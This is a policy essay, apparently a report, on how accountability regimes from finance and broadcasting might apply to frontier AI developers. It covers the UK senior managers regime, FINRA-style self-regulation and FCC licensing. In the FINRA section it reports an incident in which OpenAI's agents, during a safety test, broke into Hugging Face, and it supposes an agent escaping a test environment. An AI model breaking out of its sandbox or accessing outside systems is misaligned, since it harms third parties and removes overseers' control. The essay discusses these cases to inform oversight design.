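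The PRA's other figures are less favourable to the regime. Firms must notify it when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules, but in about four and a half years it received only 16 such notices about senior managers. At the time there were roughly 7,850 senior management posts under its rules, though one person can hold several. Firms had cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018, but the PRA could not tell whether the regime had made such cuts more common. In the year to September 2020 it received 1,360 applications to appoint senior managers, and it had never formally rejected one. Firms withdrew 98 that year, some perhaps because they expected a refusal.

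Enforcement has also been rare. From March 2016 to September 2020, the FCA opened 34 investigations and imposed one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*. The law firm HSF Kramer (2024) found that only two of the 32 senior manager cases the FCA had closed since the start of 2022 led to action. The FCA opened 12 cases in 2022 and 11 in 2023, but one in the part of 2024 that the firm covered.

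Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, reports that regulators think the regime has done more as a deterrent. This is plausible, given that a specialist quoted by the compliance news service GRIP said directors nod off when they hear about fines on companies but "sit up and pay attention" when the fine could be their own. But a small number of cases is weak evidence of deterrence, because there would also be few cases if regulators found the rule too hard to enforce. The regime has probably made it clearer who is in charge of what, and about 70% of PRA supervisors said in a 2019 survey that it had helped them hold individuals to account. It is much less certain whether the regime has prevented any failures.

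### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The government and both regulators want to halve the regime's burden on firms. They began consulting in July 2025 and published their decisions on 22 April 2026. The first changes, which the regulators could make themselves, are small, and most took effect on 24 April. For example, a criminal record check now stays valid for six months instead of three, according to *PS26/6* (2026), a summary of the new rules by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars.

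The larger changes need an Act of Parliament. The government introduced a bill in May 2026, and by July it had reached the committee stage in the House of Lords (law firm Simmons & Simmons, *SMCR+ View*, 2026). The bill would remove annual certification and the statement of responsibilities from statute, leaving regulators to decide what to require in their own rules. For some senior posts, a firm could make its own checks and notify the regulator instead of waiting for approval.

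Most of the 58 responses to the Treasury supported these changes. This is not surprising, since the respondents named in HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), which summarises the responses, are mostly financial firms and their trade associations. Large firms complained that they had to assess thousands of employees every year for certificates that had become a formality. Some said that personal liability put off foreign recruits, particularly Americans. A minority said that certification keeps people below the top level accountable, and that without it standards could diverge, especially at small firms. Others feared that a bank under pressure from its foreign parent might appoint someone a regulator would have rejected.

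The firms have a good case against annual certification, which takes a lot of time with little evidence of benefit. The statement of responsibilities deserves more protection, because the PRA relied on Abarca's to show what his job had been. Respondents objected to updating statements for every temporary change, but if statements fall out of date, managers can again dispute who was responsible. Regulators could prevent this by keeping a strict rule that statements be updated for important changes, though a later regulator could relax that rule more easily than Parliament can amend a statute.

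The FCA is extending the regime to cryptoasset firms. It expects the people who direct these firms to be in Britain and, according to Simmons & Simmons, is dismissive of the argument that the firms are too global for such rules. AI companies might well make the same argument.

### A statement of responsibilities for an AI developer

A version of the British regime for frontier developers would go further than the single chief risk officer that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, and divide the main risks among several named executives. Their statements might cover the following:

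| Responsibility | What the named executive answers for | A reasonable step the regulator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Model release | Decisions to release, delay or withdraw a model, including major updates | Read the test results as well as the summary, and recorded why any warning did not justify a delay |
| Security of weights | Every copy of the weights, including those in rented data centres | Had independent testers try to steal them, and questioned suppliers' assurances |
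| Internal use | Which unreleased models staff may use, and what AI agents may do with company systems | Set limits before first use and rehearsed switching an agent off |
| Incident reporting | Prompt and accurate reports to the regulator | Gave staff a direct way to raise incidents, and looked for unreported ones |

For security, the statement could be one sentence: "The chief security officer is responsible for preventing unauthorised copying of model weights, wherever the company or its suppliers hold them." If someone stole the weights from a cloud provider, the officer could not claim that the purchasing department was responsible for the provider's security.

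The company would have to give each duty to the person who really makes the decision. The Parliamentary Commission wanted formal responsibilities to match "the realities of power and influence within a bank". If a chief executive can overrule the head of safety and release a model, the chief executive should answer for releases. Otherwise the head of safety would take the blame for someone else's decision.

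The Commission also recommended that a departing manager write a handover certificate describing unresolved problems. This would be useful at an AI developer, where a new head of security might otherwise not learn which weaknesses the last one had tolerated. The responsibilities map could also show that nobody's statement covers internal use of models. In that case, a research team might use a powerful model for months before the executive in charge of releases had any duty to look at it.

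"Reasonable steps" would be harder to judge at AI developers than at banks. The PRA could compare Abarca's conduct with detailed rules on outsourcing, but practice is less settled on how long to test a model or how much freedom to give an agent. Banks are starting to face this problem too. The Mills Review, a July 2026 study of AI in retail finance, found that when an AI system acts within set limits and people only monitor it, a manager may struggle to show meaningful human control. It called for more guidance from the regulator, according to Simmons & Simmons. Executives at AI developers would need such guidance at least as much, because their companies use agents for research and programming.

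Penalties would need adapting as well. A ban is a serious threat to a banker because every bank in the country needs the regulators' permission to operate. A banned AI executive could move abroad, or to a developer too small for the law to cover. A fine of £81,620 would also mean little to someone with a large shareholding in a successful AI company. Deferred pay might work better. If part of an executive's shares were deferred for several years, as bankers' bonuses are, the company could cancel them when a hidden security failure came to light, even after the executive had left.

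## FINRA and the plan for an industry-funded AI regulator

American stockbrokers answer first to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by their industry, whereas bank examiners in Britain and the United States work for public bodies. FINRA writes rules for brokers, examines their firms and can expel them from the business. It is a self-regulatory organisation, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees its work. In 2026 several heads of AI companies called for a similar body for frontier developers, and the US Treasury secretary helped to draw up a plan for it.

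### How FINRA oversees brokers

The arrangement dates from the Great Depression. Gruver (2026) recalls in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation* that two senators urged President Franklin Roosevelt to take over the banking system. Roosevelt refused. For the stock market, he worked with Congress on the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which left exchanges to police themselves under the new SEC. In 1938 the Maloney Act extended the idea to dealers who traded directly with one another instead of on an exchange. It led to the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which combined in 2007 with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms to form FINRA.

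Early SEC officials meant to stay in the background. William O. Douglas, who chaired the agency in the late 1930s, wanted the exchanges to take the lead and said that "Government would keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" (quoted in Frazier, 2026, *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*).

A company that wants to sell shares to the public can choose among exchanges with different rules. But every brokerage firm, and every representative registered to trade for one, must belong to FINRA, as Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's. The money comes from industry fees, so FINRA does not have to ask Congress for it each year.

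Many of FINRA's rules resemble the duties of banks, such as supervising staff, keeping records, protecting customers and watching for fraud and money laundering. The SEC oversees all of them. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, but the public then has 60 days to comment on it and the SEC can reverse it in that time. A major change first needs public comment and the SEC's approval. This often takes a few months, while legislation usually takes far longer.

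FINRA's staff monitor firms, examine them and investigate suspected violations. Penalties include fines, repayment to customers, suspension and a permanent bar from the industry. A firm that disputes a penalty can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. If FINRA fails to act, the SEC can bring its own case.

### How the SEC tightened its control

The SEC played a limited role for about four decades. Self-regulators did not always police their members well enough, and in 1975 Congress made more of their rules and disciplinary decisions subject to the SEC's approval or review. Congress also gave the SEC more power to change their rules, write its own and enforce federal law directly. Legal scholars call this shift of authority to the SEC the "federalization" of self-regulation.

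In 1996 the SEC took action against NASD, which owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded there. Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar, and a scandal had broken in 1994 because dealers had been avoiding the odd eighths, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices wide. The SEC found that NASD had not properly investigated and enforced some of its rules, and that the dealers had exercised undue influence over it. Allegations of regulatory capture are usually hard to prove in banking, but here a government agency formally found something very close to it. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement Action* (2026) reports that the SEC's order contained 14 undertakings, including substantial representation in NASD's governance for people from outside the industry.

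FINRA has kept a version of that safeguard. Its board has 16 to 25 members, including the chief executive, and governors who represent the public outnumber those who represent the industry. On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC for permission to reverse that balance. The new board would have 13 to 20 members, with one or two more industry governors than public ones. The smallest board would have seven industry governors, five public governors and the chief executive. Industry representatives could also hold the majority on the finance, nominations and regulatory policy committees, but not on the audit committee.

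FINRA points out that NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, which removed the conflict of interest behind the 1996 order. It also says that its professional staff control enforcement decisions and that member firms play no part in judging disciplinary cases. These are reasonable points about Nasdaq and individual cases, but the board also influences which rules FINRA proposes and what it spends money on, and there the firms would be overseeing themselves. A statute creating a similar regulator for AI should therefore specify the board's composition, because a safeguard that rests on an agency's order can disappear once people forget the scandal.

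### From case-by-case intervention to a draft order

In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic that blocked foreign nationals from using its best models, and the company temporarily disabled two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI then made significant changes to its new Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Officials worried mainly about the use of such models in cyberattacks. Both companies called the interventions excessive for the problems officials had identified, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. Industry leaders also complained that the government was acting ad hoc. An earlier order by President Trump had outlined a gentler, voluntary review designed with the companies.

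Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that some officials privately considered a completely hands-off approach untenable, and described the two episodes as "improvised regulation".

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a proposal for a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he writes that artificial general intelligence, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, is probably only a few years away. Developers would submit their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

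Independent technical experts would sit on the proposed regulator's board, the industry would pay for its staff and computing, and the federal government would oversee it. Government agencies and the US national laboratories would help design the tests. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the regulator could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk praised the plan.

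Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a plan of its own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. Under the plan, an independent AI regulator would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. AI companies would help set its standards, as would Wall Street firms that were worried about cyberattacks. The report left open what the regulator would test, who would pay for it and how the SEC would oversee AI companies. The SEC's expertise is in securities, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed on a stock exchange.

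The plan also had opponents from the start. On the day of the Bloomberg report, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled more expensive American ones. David Sacks, who still advised Trump on technology, said that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of AI models.

Later in the summer, a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation circulated inside the administration but failed to win enough support, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had advised Trump against the idea, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia also opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government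 did anything more, according to Li's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Wallstreetcn article that draws on reporting by The Information.

### The companies' own version

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later The Information reported that the companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They based it on FINRA, but it would have no government oversight (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

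According to Li, the new body would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also spell out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted it had the resources to keep up.

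| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Treasury-backed plan | Companies' own body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | All brokers | Nobody at first, later anyone releasing a frontier model in the US | Unclear | Unclear |
| Who pays | Member firms | AI industry | Unclear | Unclear |
| Government overseer | SEC | Federal government | SEC | None |
| Main sanction | Expulsion from the industry | No US release, once review is compulsory | Unclear | Unclear |

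The comparison with FINRA is weakest for the companies' own body. A broker has to obey FINRA because federal law makes membership compulsory and the SEC supports its decisions. A developer that disliked the new body's standards could presumably leave. Frontier developers already belong to a voluntary group, the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates work on risk. Thomas thinks the forum could become a real self-regulatory organisation, but says it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. The new body would also lack at least legal authority and government oversight.

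Thomas also explains why compulsory membership matters. A developer that spends longer on testing releases its models later and may lose customers and investors to a less careful rival. Anthropic cited competition as its reason for dropping its commitment to pause. If every frontier developer must follow the same rules, none loses business by being careful. A statute can also protect the companies from competition law, which might otherwise treat an agreement among rivals to delay their products as an illegal cartel.

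### Reviewing models or examining companies

Hassabis's proposal borrows FINRA's funding model and its relationship with the government, but much less of its daily work. FINRA examines companies but doesn't approve each trade in advance. The proposed 30-day review of a model before release is closer to how governments approve medicines.

The choice matters because some dangers arise before a model is released. Li mentions that during a safety test, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. A review shortly before release would have come too late, but an examiner who checked how OpenAI isolated its tests might have found the weakness earlier.

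Reviewers would also lack agreed measurements. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy write that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. They conclude that certifying a model at a single moment will not work, because standard tests stop being useful once most models do well on them, and a certificate means little if the developer keeps changing the system afterwards.

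Thomas's version is closer to FINRA. A new federal agency would oversee the forum, and Congress would decide which developers had to join, based on their computing power, revenue or research spending. The forum could set a minimum time for testing, require outside audits or make companies spend a share of revenue on safety. In his example, a developer whose new model scores above a fixed threshold on a test of biological risk has to submit the results of further tests. If those results are poor, it has to reduce the danger or hold the model back. If it releases the model anyway, the forum can suspend the model and fine the company, and the agency can go to court if the forum does nothing. Thomas still concentrates on releases, but the same organisation could examine a company's security or its internal use of AI agents.

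### Paying for one's own regulator

An industry that pays its regulator may also influence it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry-funded regulation to credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. A bank that wanted to sell mortgage securities paid an agency to rate them, and an agency that gave low ratings risked losing the bank's business to a competitor.

Issuers' freedom to choose their rating agency probably did more harm to credit ratings than the fact that they paid for them. FINRA's members also pay for their own oversight, but a broker who finds FINRA too strict cannot take their fees to another regulator. Compulsory membership removes much of the pressure that spoiled credit ratings, so the early, voluntary stage of Hassabis's proposal would be the riskiest, because any developer could still leave while the body was trying to establish its reputation.

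A Council on Foreign Relations proposal would give three jobs to separate organisations with separate funding. One organisation would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, using only money from outside the industry. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium. The evaluators who run the tests would be separate from both. Nguyen used to be the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the federal institute that writes technical standards, so both know how such work is done inside government.

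Their proposal would prevent a developer from funding the people who write its safety standard. It would also give up one of FINRA's advantages, because those people would depend on Congress or donors for money. A compulsory levy might be simpler. If the law fixed each company's payment in advance, regardless of whether its models passed or failed, companies would have little financial influence over the body.

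Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, accepts that self-regulation might have a narrow role in AI but rejects it as a substitute for public regulation. Writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, he warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The history of FINRA and its predecessor, NASD, supports his main point. When self-regulation fell short, Congress had to strengthen the SEC, and in 1996 the SEC had to reform NASD. The AI companies' planned body would have no public agency above it to reform it.

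Thomas judges the record more favorably. He says the SEC has compared self-regulation with other designs and consistently concluded that the expertise, flexibility and low cost of self-regulation outweigh its known weaknesses. But the SEC is hardly a neutral judge of a system it has helped to run since 1934. Gruver, a retired Goldman Sachs partner, goes further and credits the model with making American capital markets stronger than Europe's. This is weak evidence, because the two markets differ in so many other ways. Thomas and Steele disagree less than their titles suggest, since both want the government to have power over the private body.

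### Rules written by the biggest companies

A self-regulatory organisation lets companies help write rules for their competitors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have designed the new body without Meta. According to Li, the first round of evaluations would probably not cover Meta or most developers of open models, but the standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that these developers would then have to follow standards they had little chance to influence.

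Thomas replies that compliance costs will not keep rivals out, because a frontier model already requires billions of dollars of computing. Potential competitors could also object during public comment, and the government agency could reject an unfair rule. This answers the concern about costs for the largest developers, but not the concern about the content of the rules. For instance, a rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model after release would be easy for Google to meet but would make open models impossible. There may be good safety reasons for that rule, but the companies that would gain from it should not decide whether to adopt it.

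The small number of companies makes this harder. FINRA has thousands of members, and no single firm matters very much to it, but an AI body might have only a dozen. Thomas would give each member a seat on the board, so with 12 members the board would need at least 13 independent directors to outvote them. He admits that a small membership concentrates power, and suggests strong protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to step in. He also thinks officials can watch a dozen companies far more closely than 3,000, whereas Bernard Madoff, who ran a huge investment fraud, could hide among thousands of brokers.

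### Secret findings

According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, an AI evaluator would soon have to deal with state secrets, which FINRA has never had to do. If the evaluator found that a new model could break into a power grid's control systems, that finding would be useful to an attacker. The evaluator would also have access to unreleased models from every frontier developer, which would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

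They warn that heavy secrecy might turn the body into a branch of the intelligence services without the usual legal protections, but that if it avoided sensitive subjects, the United States might first learn about a dangerous capability from an adversary.

Some of this is manageable. Evaluators could test models on the developers' computers, so that the weights never left the company. They could publish whether a model passed and send the dangerous details only to the developer and a few officials with security clearance. The public would then have to take part of the result on trust, as it does with confidential bank ratings, which is another reason to have independent board members. Foreign governments would find it even harder to trust the results. The three authors expect allies in Europe and Asia to be reluctant to let an American body funded by American companies set international standards.

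### How much power a private body may hold

Any version of the plan with real sanctions would also raise a constitutional question. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress generally cannot let a private organisation coerce people without government supervision. Courts have allowed private bodies to help run a regulatory scheme if they remain subordinate to public officials, who must keep the final say. The doctrine requires more government control as the private body gains more power over people who have not agreed to obey it.

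Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, examines the problem in an August 2026 paper, *Move Fast and Delegate Things*. In the abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he accepts the main arguments for using private experts: the government has too little expertise in AI, its procedures are slow or arbitrary, and other countries might accept an independent evaluator more readily than a federal one. But he thinks supporters have paid too little attention to the recurring failures of self-regulation and its constitutional limits.

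A lawsuit against FINRA is already testing those limits. FINRA tried to expel a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, through an expedited process, and Alpine sued. In a preliminary ruling in November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member this way before the SEC had reviewed the merits of the case. The court was judging Alpine's chances of winning and did not finally settle the question. It reached this conclusion because the penalty is so severe. A broker cannot do business outside FINRA, so expulsion may destroy a firm before any public official has considered whether it deserves this. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that Congress authorised to regulate American horse racing, has faced similar challenges.

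An AI body that could block a model's release would probably face the same objection, because a developer might lose billions of dollars and several years of research from a single decision. According to Frazier, loose government oversight would let the private body exercise public power without enough accountability, but reviewing everything it does would bring back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

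His answer is to have private organisations develop tests, run them and audit companies. A federal agency would make any decision to compel disclosure, punish a company or stop a release, or would review the decision quickly and independently before it took effect. Congress would set deadlines for these reviews, decide whether a company could release a model with temporary safeguards while it appealed, and choose one court to hear the most serious disputes.

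Frazier also wants several small private bodies instead of one large one. A body for cyber risks might report to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models were capable enough to need testing and set minimum standards for all evaluators. Competition could improve the tests and show which evaluators were too lenient.

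The division between private testing and public coercion is persuasive and fits the Alpine ruling. Splitting the tests among specialised bodies is less attractive. Frazier recognises that developers might look for the most lenient evaluator, which is how credit ratings went wrong, and relies on CAISI's minimum standards to prevent this. A general-purpose model can also raise both cyber and biological risks, so each body would need its own access and scarce experts, and spies would have more targets. None of the bodies might examine a company's weak internal controls, since these are neither a biological nor a cyber problem.

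Public review can be quick. If Hassabis's evaluators finished their tests in 20 days, a federal official would still have 10 days to confirm or reject a recommendation to block the release. Emergencies need a different procedure. If an agent escaped from a developer's test environment, regulators might have only a few hours to act, and a private body could do little if it had to wait for permission. Congress could give a named federal official the power to order an immediate suspension on the private body's advice, and let the company challenge the order in court within days.

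## American broadcast licences and the public interest duty

Some plans for an AI regulator would let officials decide whether a company may release its models. American broadcasters have worked under a similar power since 1927. A radio or television station needs a federal licence, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can refuse to renew it if the station has not served the public interest. Courts have used this system to make stations answer to their viewers and tell the truth to the agency. But politicians in each party accuse the other party of using it to influence what stations say, and in November 2026 a federal judge stopped the FCC from using it against the television network ABC.

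### How the licence works

The Communications Act of 1934 requires the FCC to grant a licence if this would serve the "public convenience, interest, or necessity". Congress borrowed the phrase from the regulation of railways and utilities and did not define it. A licence lets one company use one frequency in one area for a fixed term, originally three years and now normally eight.

The FCC's *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss, Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Relief* (2026), a brief from the ABC case, describes how licence renewal works. The agency must renew a licence if the station has served the public interest and has committed neither serious violations nor smaller ones that together form a pattern of abuse. Viewers and others with a direct interest can file a petition to deny renewal, and the station can respond. If the filings leave "a substantial and material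 question of fact", the FCC must hold a full hearing. The station stays on air until the hearing and any appeals are over.

Until 1996 a rival could also apply for the same channel, and the FCC would compare the two applicants. Congress abolished these contests, so a station that has behaved reasonably can now expect to keep its licence. To revoke a licence before it expires, the agency has to prove its case.

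The FCC judges owners as well as stations. The Act limits foreign ownership, and the agency has long restricted how many stations one company may own. It also considers an owner's character, and since 1986 has looked mainly for misconduct relevant to whether the owner will obey its rules and be truthful with it. Every sale of a station needs the FCC's approval, so the agency can also apply the public interest test to mergers.

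Section 326 of the Act denies the FCC any "power of censorship" and forbids it to impose conditions that interfere with free speech. Yet an agency that has to decide whether a station has served the public can hardly ignore its programmes. The White House's Office of Telecommunications Policy (1973) called this a "unique dilemma". In 1960 the FCC said it could not base a licensing decision on its own view of what makes a good programme. But in a notice to broadcasters on 28 May 2026, the FCC (2026) stressed its power to consider programming, quoting court decisions that treat this as part of the power to license.

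### The scarcity argument

The First Amendment would not allow the government to license newspapers in this way. The Supreme Court has accepted such licensing for broadcasting because frequencies are scarce. Two stations that use the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so the government has to choose between them.

In *NBC v. United States* (1943), the radio networks challenged FCC rules that denied licences to stations with certain restrictive network contracts. The Court upheld the rules. It reasoned that because more people wanted to broadcast than the available frequencies could accommodate, refusing a licence on public interest grounds did not deny the applicant free speech. It also thought the public interest standard was as concrete as such a complicated subject allowed.

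In 1964 the preacher Billy James Hargis attacked the journalist Fred Cook on a small Pennsylvania radio station, which refused to give Cook free time to reply. The FCC ordered it to do so, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). The Court held that nobody has a constitutional right to a broadcast licence and that the rights of viewers and listeners come before those of broadcasters. Five years later it struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a similar right of reply in newspapers.

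The economist Ronald Coase had already attacked the scarcity argument in a 1959 article, *The Federal Communications Commission*. He pointed out that land and newsprint are scarce too, and that people usually allocate them by price. He argued that the government could define rights to frequencies and sell them without judging what the buyers broadcast. His argument has become stronger as cable and the internet have given people other ways to reach an audience.

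The FCC replies that it still gives one company exclusive use of a frequency, and that auctions of such frequencies raise billions of dollars. This is a reasonable argument for asking broadcasters for something in return. But many owners paid the previous owners a price that reflected the licence's value, as Disney did when it bought ABC's parent company in 1996.

### How viewers took on WLBT

WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, promoted racial segregation on air. It rarely showed Black people, who made up about 45% of the population in its main service area. In 1955 it cut off a network programme featuring Thurgood Marshall, then the country's leading civil rights lawyer, and blamed a technical fault.

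In 1964 the United Church of Christ had volunteers monitor a week of WLBT's programmes. Together with local Black leaders, it then petitioned the FCC to refuse renewal. The agency dismissed the petition because at the time it heard only from parties who stood to lose money or whose signals suffered interference. However, it renewed the station's licence for only one year.

In 1966 the federal appeals court in Washington overruled the FCC and held that responsible representatives of the audience could contest a renewal, because the licence existed for the audience's benefit. After a hearing, the FCC renewed the licence again. In 1969 the court found that the agency had treated the viewers as opponents who had to prove their case, when it should have welcomed their evidence. The court called the FCC's conduct "beyond repair" and cancelled the renewal. A nonprofit group took over the station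 in 1971.

The viewers supplied evidence that the regulator had not collected itself, but they also needed a court willing to overrule the regulator twice. This matters when legislators propose public participation as a cure for regulatory capture.

### How RKO General lost a station

RKO General, a subsidiary of General Tire, owned television stations in Boston, Los Angeles and New York, along with many radio stations. Rivals applied for its Los Angeles channel in 1965 and later for its Boston channel. While the Boston case was before the FCC, the SEC was investigating General Tire over secret political contributions and payments abroad, and RKO did not tell the FCC what it knew.

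In 1980 the FCC voted 4-3 to take all three television stations away from RKO. It relied on several grounds, including General Tire's misconduct outside broadcasting and its pressure on suppliers to advertise on RKO's stations. The appeals court rejected most of these in 1981. It upheld the loss of the Boston licence only because RKO had not been candid with the agency during the proceedings. The court reasoned that the FCC has thousands of licensees and cannot investigate every statement they make, so it must be able to rely on what they say.

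Six years later an FCC judge found RKO unfit to hold any licence, partly because of further dishonesty. RKO sold its remaining stations instead of contesting the case to the end, and Disney bought the one in Los Angeles.

The case made the duty of candour credible, but at great expense. In 1973 the journalist Martin Mayer wrote in TV Guide, in an article reprinted by the Office of Telecommunications Policy, that the Los Angeles challenge had already lasted more than seven years. In a similar contest for a New York channel, the hearings had produced 15,000 pages of testimony, the challenger had spent $300,000, and the station had probably spent more than $1 million.

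### The fairness doctrine

The best-known public interest duty was the fairness doctrine, which required stations to cover controversial public issues and to include contrasting views. It began in 1949, when the FCC reversed its 1941 position that stations should not broadcast editorials. The FCC later added rules on personal attacks, which were at issue in *Red Lion*, and sometimes required stations to give free time to people who could not pay to reply.

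The doctrine left stations wide discretion, and the FCC upheld few complaints, but answering a complaint could still be expensive. In his 1976 book *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment*, Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, described how Democratic Party operatives in the 1960s had organised fairness complaints against right-wing radio stations, hoping the stations would drop right-wing programmes to avoid the expense. Cook's complaint against the Pennsylvania station was connected with that campaign, though the Supreme Court did not know this when it decided *Red Lion*.

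The FCC concluded in 1985 that the fairness doctrine discouraged coverage of controversial issues, which it was meant to promote. A station could avoid complaints by staying away from such issues, and broadcasters described editorials and programmes they had dropped for this reason. The agency stopped enforcing the main doctrine in August 1987, soon after President Reagan vetoed a bill that would have written it into law. In Britain, Ofcom still enforces impartiality rules for broadcasters.

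Broadcasters had an interest in saying that the doctrine silenced them, so what happened after it ended is better evidence. The economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa found in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997) that the share of AM stations with news, talk and other informational formats rose from about 7% in 1987 to about 28% in 1995. That fits the claim that the doctrine had suppressed such programmes. But music was moving to FM in those years, and satellites had made national talk shows cheap to distribute, so the end of the doctrine can explain only part of the increase. The figures also don't measure whether listeners heard more than one side.

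### A threat that officials rarely carried out

Refusals to renew a licence have always been rare. According to Mayer, by early 1973 the FCC was handling about 2,700 renewals a year but had never refused to renew a regular three-year licence at the request of a group that wanted the channel for itself. A Boston newspaper had lost its television station to a rival, but the newspaper had been running it on a temporary licence. REC Networks, which advises small radio stations, says that the FCC has usually been quick to reject objections about programmes or hiring and renew the licence.

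Even repeated violations seldom cost a station its licence. In spring 2026 the FCC dealt with SPB, a radio licensee that had kept breaking the rules on its online public file, where stations must list the local issues they have covered. The Desk (2026), a broadcasting news site, reports that SPB agreed to pay $1,000, a sum reduced because it could not afford more. The FCC allowed the renewal, but for a shortened term. It also dismissed an objector's petition because he did not live in the station's service area, though it considered and rejected his arguments.

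Non-renewal is so severe a penalty that it is hard to use, so a careless station has little to fear from it. But no station can be sure of renewal, and this gives influence to people who might oppose it. The Office of Telecommunications Policy observed that the threat of non-renewal affects a station throughout its licence term. In the early 1970s, the managers of ABC's San Francisco station spent more than half their time, including four or five evenings a week, negotiating with community groups to prevent petitions against its renewal. Another company, Capital Cities, set aside $1 million over three years for programmes that minority advisory councils would help to choose.

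Some of these deals improved local television, as stations hired more Black staff and covered neighbourhoods they had ignored. But the government could also use stations' fear of losing their licences. When Clay Whitehead, who ran the White House Office of Telecommunications Policy, announced plans to make renewal easier, he also warned stations that they could lose their licences if they did not balance what he called "ideological plugola" from the networks. The warning could work without anyone refusing a renewal, so there was no decision for a court to review.

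### Mergers, Kimmel and the ABC licences

Brendan Carr became chairman of the FCC in January 2025, and the agency soon reopened a complaint that CBS had distorted the news in editing an interview with Kamala Harris. President Trump was suing the network over the same interview. CBS's parent company, Paramount, needed the FCC's approval to merge with the film company Skydance. In July 2025 Paramount paid $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit. Later that month the FCC approved the merger, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias and to have no diversity programmes.

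That September the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel angered conservatives with remarks about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. According to ABC's later court complaint (2026), Carr said that companies could act on Kimmel or there would be "additional work for the FCC ahead". Nexstar, which was seeking the FCC's approval to buy another station owner, dropped Kimmel's show from its stations, and ABC suspended it for several days.

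On 23 April 2026 the ABC host Jimmy Kimmel made a joke about the president and his wife, and on 27 April the couple called for ABC to remove him. The next day the FCC ordered all eight stations that ABC owns to apply for licence renewal within 30 days, although their licences were due to expire between 2028 and 2031.

*Opposition of Former Chairs, Commissioners, Chiefs of Staff, General Counsels* (Goodman, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents the views of former FCC officials appointed under both parties. None of them had seen the FCC order an early licence renewal in their decades at the agency. The FCC gave ABC such an order one day after giving one to another company, Bridge News. The last order before those two was in 1972 and concerned a station that had promised to keep playing rhythm and blues for its Black audience and then switched to country music. The FCC wanted to know whether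 the owner had misled the agency.

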